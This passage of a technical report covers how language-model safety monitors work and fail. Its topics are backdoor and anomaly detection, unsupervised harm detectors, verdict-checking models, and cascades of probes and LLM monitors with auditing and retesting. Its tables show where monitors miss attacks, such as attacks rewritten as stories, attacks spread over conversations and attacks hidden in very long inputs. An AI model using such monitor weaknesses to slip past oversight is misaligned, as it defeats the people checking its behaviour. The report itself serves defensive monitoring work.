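Combining detectors may not help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor's and 0.99 with the feature count's, so these detectors tend to fail on the same tasks. Attribution features were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply joining them to the activations didn't improve detection.

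### Testing whether inputs share a mechanism

A newer method does not use activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a new input depends on the same parts of the model as a set of trusted inputs. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on every trusted input. They do the same for the new input, using the model's own answer as the label. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages one answer should damage the other, so their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score indicates an anomaly.

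On a version of Gemma 2 2B with a simple backdoor, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.999 at every stage of training, while the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 to 0.943 as the backdoor became established. When the model had to infer the trigger from context, the method reached 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.454 for an autoencoder. The method also remained accurate on a model whose training had made the backdoor harder to see in its activations.

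These results are much stronger than those on quirky models, but the task was probably easier. In the simple and context-based tests, every triggered response was the same hostile sentence, which a keyword filter would have caught. An ordinary-looking answer reached in an abnormal way is harder to detect. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated the two kinds of behaviour in some quirky models, which is closer to that case.

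The method needs access to the weights and many passes through the model, so it takes far more compute than an activation probe. It also needs trusted items on which both the model's process and its answer were normal. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of the trusted set, such as 5%, or adapting it to the scores of recent traffic. With an adaptive threshold, a gradual rise in abnormal behaviour could come to look normal.

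### Detecting harm from safe examples alone

Some researchers use anomaly scores to detect harm directly, in the hope of catching new kinds of attack for which there are no labelled examples. The September 2026 paper by Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, does this with about 206,000 safe examples per watched model. Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

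1. Take the watched model's activations at the end of its response.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to turn them into a much longer list of features, typically about 16,000, of which about 100 are active.
3. Group the safe examples into clusters, and keep only the features that are most often active across all of them.
4. Assign a new item to the nearest cluster and add up its differences from the cluster's centre on the features kept.

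"Local sparsity" is the idea that similar inputs share a small set of active features, so a detector can compare them on far fewer dimensions. On Llama 3 8B, 22 dimensions were enough to explain 90% of the variation within a typical cluster.

A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster and uses reconstruction error. The table gives averages for five watched models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. The Gaussian mixture fits several bell-shaped clusters to the activations, and the supervised probe learns from labelled harmful examples.

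| Detector | AUROC | Harmful items caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 47.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 60.7% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47.2% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 61.5% |
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 94.3% |

The new detectors were only slightly better than the older ones, and all four unsupervised methods missed far more than the probe did. The evidence that local structure is what matters is also mixed. A version of FreqMask-KM that chose the most active features separately for each cluster had an average AUROC of only 0.790.

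These tests also favoured the detector, because the reference data included safe examples from the same benchmarks as the test items. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two new sources, everyday sentence completions and helpful conversations, FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six watched models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so harmful items tended to get lower anomaly scores than harmless ones. The detector had been measuring how unfamiliar the items were, and in the first test the unfamiliar items happened to be the harmful ones.

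Chen and colleagues then used labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data to rescale the scores within each cluster. This raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. The rescaling worked because harmful items and new harmless items were concentrated in different clusters. But the detector was no longer unsupervised, and the labelled harmless items came from the same two sources as the test data, so a third new source could cause the same false alarms.

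### Confidence compared with distance

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared confidence with a distance score as ways to find an image classifier's mistakes. The distance score measured how far an image's internal features were from the average for its predicted class. The classifier was right on 92.9% of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Because the experiment used images, it is only indirect evidence about text monitors.

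| Score | AUROC for finding errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance combined | 0.881 | 34 |

Confidence gave a better ranking than distance, and adding distance to confidence and entropy (a closely related measure of uncertainty) made the ranking worse. Distance also made it harder to certify a limit on errors. With 250 labelled images and a 5% limit, a rule based on confidence could accept 71% of the test images, while no rule based on distance could be certified.

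This is consistent with the case against using confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, because every test image belonged to one of the ten classes the classifier had learned. Gogulapati did not test shifted data, trained only one classifier, and used a distance that ignores correlations between features. The result does suggest that an operator should keep the two signals separate, using confidence to find doubtful cases among familiar inputs and distance to find unfamiliar ones. If each check flags at most 2.5% of familiar harmless traffic, the two together flag at most 5% of it.

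### A second model that checks the verdict

Another option is to train a second model to predict when the monitor is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, October 2026) develops this method for services whose privacy rules prevent people from reading users' messages. The second model, trained on public labelled data, sees the text and the monitor's verdict, but not the monitor's logits, and estimates the chance that the verdict is right.

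To imitate an unfamiliar service, the researchers held out one of 13 datasets at a time, trained the second model on the other 12, and tested it on the one held out. They tried GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples in its prompt, three smaller fine-tuned language models, and small embedding-based classifiers. GPT-5.4 returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so the ECE figures below come from the best of the other models. The last column gives the result of treating every verdict as certainly right.

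| Guard | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4's accuracy at judging its verdicts | Lowest ECE of a second model | ECE if every verdict is trusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 0.223 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 0.206 | 0.307 |

A fine-tuned Phi-4 judging GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the lowest ECE overall, 0.206. If that error were all overconfidence, a verdict Phi-4 rated 90% likely to be right would be right about 70% of the time. The judging model therefore needs calibration too, and results on the held-out datasets show how badly it can perform without labels from the new setting.

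That is not surprising, because the second model is effectively another guard. With only two labels, its estimate of the chance that a verdict is right also gives a risk score for the text. GPT-5.4's advantage may therefore come mostly from being a much more capable judge than the guards it checked.

The second model's ranking was more useful than its probabilities. Phi-4's AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts was between 0.73 and 0.78 for the three guards. The best second model for each guard could keep the highest-scoring 24% to 36% of the verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, leaving the rest for a stronger reviewer. Another version, for services that don't let even a model read the text, used only a noisy binary fingerprint of each message. It kept 14% of the verdicts for one guard and under 2% for the other two.

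Faulkner and colleagues advise operators to choose the cut-off from observed error rates instead of assuming the probabilities are accurate. However, they measured the retained shares using the labels of the held-out datasets, and a service that can't inspect its own traffic has no labels for that traffic.

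## Passing doubtful cases to a stronger monitor and checking the system in use

Having a stronger reviewer check everything usually costs too much, so operators typically use a cascade, in which a cheap monitor scores all traffic and passes selected items to a more expensive model or a person. Items that the cheap monitor doesn't pass on are not reviewed again.

### One monitor, two in parallel, or a cascade

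Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. The small monitor has a low threshold, so it catches 95% of the harmful items with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The stronger monitor catches 90% of the harmful items it receives, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In a cascade, the small monitor passes 95 harmful items and 19,998 harmless ones to the stronger monitor, or 20,093 in total. The stronger monitor catches 85.5 of the harmful items on average and wrongly flags 200 of the harmless ones. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming the two monitors' errors are independent.

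| Arrangement | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Items the stronger monitor checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap monitor alone | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Stronger monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,000,000 |
| Parallel, either can raise an alarm | 99.5 | 29,797 | 0.3% | 1,000,000 |
| Parallel, both must agree | 85.5 | 200 | 30% | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 85.5 | 200 | 30% | 20,093 |

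The cascade raises the same alarms as two parallel monitors that must agree, but the stronger monitor checks only 2% of the items. Letting either monitor raise an alarm catches nearly everything, but it produces about 150 times as many false alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only adds a log entry, but not if it blocks a user.

If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one check by the cheap and the stronger monitor, and r is the share of items referred, then:

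cost per item = c₁ + r × c₂

If the stronger monitor costs 100 times as much per check, the cascade costs about 3% as much as running the stronger monitor on everything.

The cascade misses 14.5 harmful items. The stronger monitor wrongly clears 9.5 of them. The other five never reach it, so even a perfect stronger monitor would not catch them.

The stronger monitor's 1% false-alarm rate is probably the least realistic number in the example, because the harmless items it receives already looked suspicious. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests, but 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. If the stronger monitor wrongly flagged 14.1% of the harmless items referred to it, the cascade would produce about 2,800 false alarms instead of 200, and only 3% of its alarms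 would be real.

### Which scores to refer

The cascade above uses a low-threshold rule, which refers everything above a low risk score to the stronger monitor for a decision. The alternative is a middle-band rule, which clears items below a lower threshold, flags items above an upper one, and refers only those in between.

Suppose 60 of the 100 harmful items and 0.1% of the harmless ones score above the upper threshold. The middle-band rule flags these 60 attacks immediately, and the stronger monitor catches 31.5 of the 35 in the band. The total is 91.5, six more than under the low-threshold rule, because the stronger monitor can no longer clear attacks with high scores. But the rule also flags about 1,000 harmless items without checking them with the stronger monitor, so false alarms rise from 200 to about 1,190. It saves only 1,060 of the 20,093 checks. When harm is rare, the low-threshold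 rule is usually the better choice, unless missing a few more attacks is much worse than a thousand false alarms.

Under both rules, a harmful item scored near zero never reaches the stronger monitor. For example, Prompt-Guard-2 86M scored 53% of the direct injections in Biswas's tests below 0.004, so a cascade that used it with that threshold could catch at most 47% of them, however good the stronger monitor was. The operator can get some of these items to the stronger monitor by also referring those with high anomaly scores, whatever their risk scores.

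The larger model may also do no better on an item that the small model is unsure about. Hao and colleagues refer items according to how much the larger model is likely to improve on the small one. They calibrate both models on labelled data and group the items by the small model's confidence. For each group, they subtract the small model's average confidence from the larger model's. The small model handles the groups where the difference is smallest.

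For example, the small model might have a confidence of 0.60 on one group and 0.75 on another, while the large model has 0.65 and 0.95. Referring the second group raises expected accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with five for the first, even though the small model is less sure about the first. Choosing groups this way only works if both models' confidence is calibrated. It also misses attacks scored near zero, because they share a group with a huge number of harmless items on which both models are confident and right.

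### When both monitors find the same cases hard

Language models often make the same mistakes, so the two monitors' errors are unlikely to be independent. The effect depends on the arrangement.

If either of two parallel monitors can raise an alarm, they miss only the attacks that both of them miss. If the small monitor misses five of the 100 attacks, the stronger one misses ten, and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.5 attacks on average and catches 99.5. If the five attacks that the small monitor misses are all among the stronger one's ten, the pair catches 95, the same number as the small monitor alone.

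Shared errors also reduce the number of attacks caught under the middle-band rule, because the attacks in the band are the ones that were hard for the small monitor to classify. Suppose the stronger monitor would miss ten of the 100 attacks if it checked them all. If all ten are among the 35 in the band, it catches 25 of those 35 instead of 31.5, and the cascade's total falls from 91.5 to 85.

Under the low-threshold rule, shared errors mainly limit how much the operator can gain by referring more cases. Lowering the threshold until the last five of the 100 attacks also reach the stronger monitor would add 4.5 catches if the two monitors' errors were independent, but none if the stronger monitor misses those five too.

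Shared errors on harmless items can do even more damage. The stronger monitor alone would raise 9,999 false alarms on this traffic. The cascade removes nearly all of them only because the two monitors rarely raise the same false alarms. If the weaker monitor also flags every harmless item that the stronger one flags, all 9,999 remain. The operator should therefore measure the second stage's error rates on referred items, not on a general test set.

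### Activation probes followed by a language model

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested cascades that start with a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The probe detects "high-stakes" conversations, such as those about medical symptoms, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. This category is broader than harmful requests. The researchers trained the probe on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other datasets, which GPT-4o had labelled.

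The probe used about a millionth of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter language model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be the only basis for acting on a user, but that the probe could be a useful first filter at a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more high-stakes conversations. At 20%, the second stage would have to check about 200,000 of every million conversations.

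In their cascade, the probe scored every item, and a language model also scored the items closest to the probe's median score. The final score for those items was the average of the two models' scores. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored only 40% of the items, the cascade performed as well as that model did alone on all of them. More generally, cascades matched a language model alone with a third to half of the compute. Adding a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model improved on the probe's results, even though that model performed worse than the probe by itself. But adding a prompted 1-billion-parameter model made the results much worse.

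The median rule depends on the makeup of the test sets. Half the items in them were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly where the probe was least certain. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, the median item is ordinary. Referring the middle 40% would then send 400,000 ordinary items per million to the language model and leave the highest-scoring 300,000, including most of the attacks, to the probe alone. McKenzie and colleagues chose the median because their probes were imperfectly calibrated and usually gave scores that were too low. They advise against using the rule in a deployed system.

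The tests may also overstate how well the cascade works, because the researchers removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. Those are the cases a cascade most needs to handle well.

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is closer to a deployed system. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to score each item and referred those with scores in a middle band to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tried many pairs of thresholds on validation data instead of placing a symmetric band around the alarm threshold, because false alarms and misses were weighted differently. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, which implies that it referred about 2% of items if they were of similar length. Referring about 8% reduced the error further. Past the point of lowest error, referring more items increased the error.

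The probe and Flash had different weaknesses, which may be why the combination worked. The table gives their error rates on the test sets, along with those of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **False-alarm rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary very long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
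| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Very long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of spending. Pro missed more attacks in all five rows and raised fewer false alarms in all four, so it may simply be less likely to classify something as harmful. Both models returned only a verdict, so there was no threshold to adjust. The results are quite uncertain, though, and the error bars of most cascades overlap.

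These results come from experiments, not from measuring the probes in Google's live service. They are also error rates at chosen thresholds, so they don't show whether a probe score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which compares probes and fine-tuned classifiers at detecting content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes all of them as "calibrated" to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This means that the researchers set each threshold to produce that refusal rate, not that the scores match observed frequencies. At those thresholds, the probes were about as robust as the fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

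### When the small model's confidence chooses the cases

Probes and guard models usually give finely graded scores, but a general chat model may have to state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested cascades of this kind for grading at Khan Academy, an education organisation. The models judged whether students' conversations about mathematics problems met a marking criterion. Three experts had judged each of the 2,100 cases, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

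A small model gave a verdict and then a confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence was below a threshold, a large model from the same company decided instead. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept the two-model system's kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. Kappa measures agreement with the experts beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4-nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then Pro |
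|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| ECE of that confidence | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.097 |
| Distinct confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Cases referred | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Saving compared with the large model alone | 76% | 49% | 81% |

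No threshold met the target for the Gemini pair, because Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all close to 100. Burleigh could refer either 13% of the cases or all of them, with no useful option in between.

Burleigh concludes that the quality of the small model's confidence determined whether the cascade worked. The Gemini pair supports this, as its cascade closed 61% of the gap between its small and large models, compared with 53% for the Claude cascade. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Claude Haiku was already close to Opus and there was less to gain. The better evidence is that Haiku's 13 confidence values left room to refer more cases, while Flash-Lite's three did not.

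Burleigh also attributes GPT-5.4-nano's high referral rate to underconfidence, but its weaker ranking and larger gap to the full model are more likely explanations. Raising all of its confidence values and the threshold by the same amount would not change which cases are referred. Calibration would matter if an operator reused a threshold from another task without labels to check it.

The large models also did worse on the referred cases. Opus had a kappa of 0.819 overall but 0.471 on the cases Haiku referred, where Haiku's own kappa was 0.211. The experts disagreed with each other more often where Haiku was less confident, so some of these cases probably have no clear answer. An operator who predicted the cascade's performance from Opus's overall result would overestimate it.

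Referred cases also take longer, because the user waits for both models. The Claude cascade cut the median time from 5.3 to 2.1 seconds, but one case in 20 still took more than 8.2 seconds.

### Training the first stage to refer its mistakes

Developers can also train a small model to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, do this with a loss called Gatekeeper. They take a model that has already learned its task and fine-tune it with a different loss for correct and incorrect predictions:

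loss = α × (log loss on correct predictions) + (1 − α) × KL(p ‖ uniform) on incorrect predictions

The KL term is zero when the model gives every label the same probability. For a monitor with two labels, it pushes the risk score of a wrongly labelled item towards 0.5. During training, a missed attack scored 0.01 would therefore move up towards the range of scores that the cascade passes to the stronger monitor. Operators want to fix confident misses like this one, but the term may not help with attacks unlike those in the training data.

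The researchers tested Gatekeeper on images, text, and images with text. In the text experiments, Gemma 2B could refer questions to Gemma 7B. The researchers mainly measured what share of the possible improvement over random referral a cascade achieved. Gatekeeper raised this share sevenfold on one set of science questions and tenfold on another. The share can't exceed 1, so the untuned model must have scored 0.1 or less on the second set, barely better than random referral. Simply telling the model to be less confident when unsure did not reliably help.

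A low α improved referral the most but made the small model less accurate overall. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as the model unlearning hard cases to concentrate on easy ones. This trade-off is reasonable if the stronger model is always available, but risky if the small model has to work alone during an outage.

The loss doesn't produce calibrated probabilities either. Suppose 80% of the items in a group are harmful, but the monitor can't tell which ones and labels them all "unsafe". The loss is lowest at a risk score of about 0.98 when α = 0.5 and about 0.66 when α = 0.1, whereas a calibrated score would be 0.80 in both cases. The operator would have to correct the scores before using them as probabilities. None of these experiments involved safety monitoring.

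### How much the first stage may decide alone

An operator may want to limit the share of harmful items among those the small monitor lets through. One way is to choose the most permissive threshold that meets the limit on labelled data. In Messoudi and Mansar's tests, this rule exceeded the limit about half the time. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact case in which a rule of this type breaks the limit, even though the labelled data come from the same source as the new items.

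A more permissive threshold can lower the observed error rate as well as raise it, because each additional harmless item lowers the rate and each harmful one raises it. With many thresholds to choose from, the search tends to stop at one where the sample's error rate was low by chance.

Wang and colleagues instead start from a stricter threshold, certified on separate data, and search only a limited number of items beyond it. The allowed number depends on the safety margin:

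margin = share accepted × (limit − error rate among accepted items)

Suppose the error limit is 5% and the starting threshold accepts half of the items with a 1% error rate. The margin is then 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.01), or 0.02. With 1,000 calibration items, the less conservative of the paper's two rules lets the search extend about 20 items beyond the starting threshold, roughly 2% of the sample. Like a conformal guarantee, this guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The experiments used question answering, where errors are much more common than attacks are in ordinary traffic.

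### Auditing what the system passes

Reviewers who check only alarms learn how many are false but not what the system missed, so they also need to label a random sample of the items it passed. A sample of 3,000 is enough to detect a serious failure. If harmful items, such as a new kind of misuse, made up 0.1% of the passed items, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

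A sample of 3,000 is far too small to check the cascade in the opening example. That cascade lets through 14.5 harmful items in a million, so the sample would contain 0.04 of them on average. Confirming a rate that low would take about 207,000 labelled items, none of them harmful.

As in a calibration test, the operator can label more of the items just below the referral threshold and weight the results, but the sample should still include the lowest-scoring items, because attacks that the small monitor confidently misses are among them. Another option is to send a random 1% of the unreferred items to the stronger monitor. In the example, this adds 9,799 checks, about half the number of ordinary referrals. These checks would produce about 98 false alarms and catch almost none of the missed attacks, so people would have to review what the stronger monitor flags. Attacks that both monitors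 miss would remain hidden.

An operator can also run a few hundred known attacks through the complete system every week and record which stage stopped each one. The operator needs to add attacks from recent incidents regularly, or the test will only show that the system still catches old ones.

### Tracking scores and referral rates

An operator can track scores and referral rates continuously because neither needs labels. In the example, the small monitor refers about 2.01% of a million items, and chance alone would rarely move that rate by more than 0.03 percentage points. A rise to 2.2% therefore means something has changed, such as the users, the watched model or the monitor. Referral rates can move much further on unfamiliar data, as they did in the *UniGuard* tests.

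A stable referral rate is poor evidence that the monitor still catches attacks. If the small monitor missed all 100 attacks, it would refer 19,998 items instead of 20,093. That difference of 95 is smaller than the ordinary random variation of about 140. The overall distribution of scores is also poor evidence, because attacks make up so little of it.

Tracking referrals separately by language, product and input length helps because a large change in a small group can go unnoticed in the total. It also helps to track the share of referrals that the stronger monitor confirms. If that share falls, the small monitor may be referring more harmless items or fewer attacks, or the stronger monitor may have become less sensitive. Labelling some of the referred items will show which.

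### Retesting after a change

The operator should retest the whole cascade after a change to either monitor or to the watched model. An update to the watched model can change the text that output monitors read, and it changes the activations that a probe reads even when the text stays the same. Replacing the small monitor changes which cases reach the stronger one, so the stronger monitor's old error rates may no longer apply even if it hasn't changed.

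Retraining a monitor on the same data can change its performance. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and found that individual probes varied substantially. A threshold chosen for one probe may not suit another.

A monitor also needs retesting when new features are added, even if all the models stay the same. One attention probe, trained on short inputs, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks inside very long inputs. If a company tested this probe on short messages and then let users upload whole code repositories, the probe could miss most attacks in those uploads, even though neither the probe nor its threshold had changed.

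After choosing new thresholds for the small monitor, the operator should test the stronger monitor on the items the small one would now refer to it. Before switching to the new cascade, the operator should run it alongside the old one on live traffic for a few days, acting only on the old one's alarms, to see how many referrals and alarms to expect.
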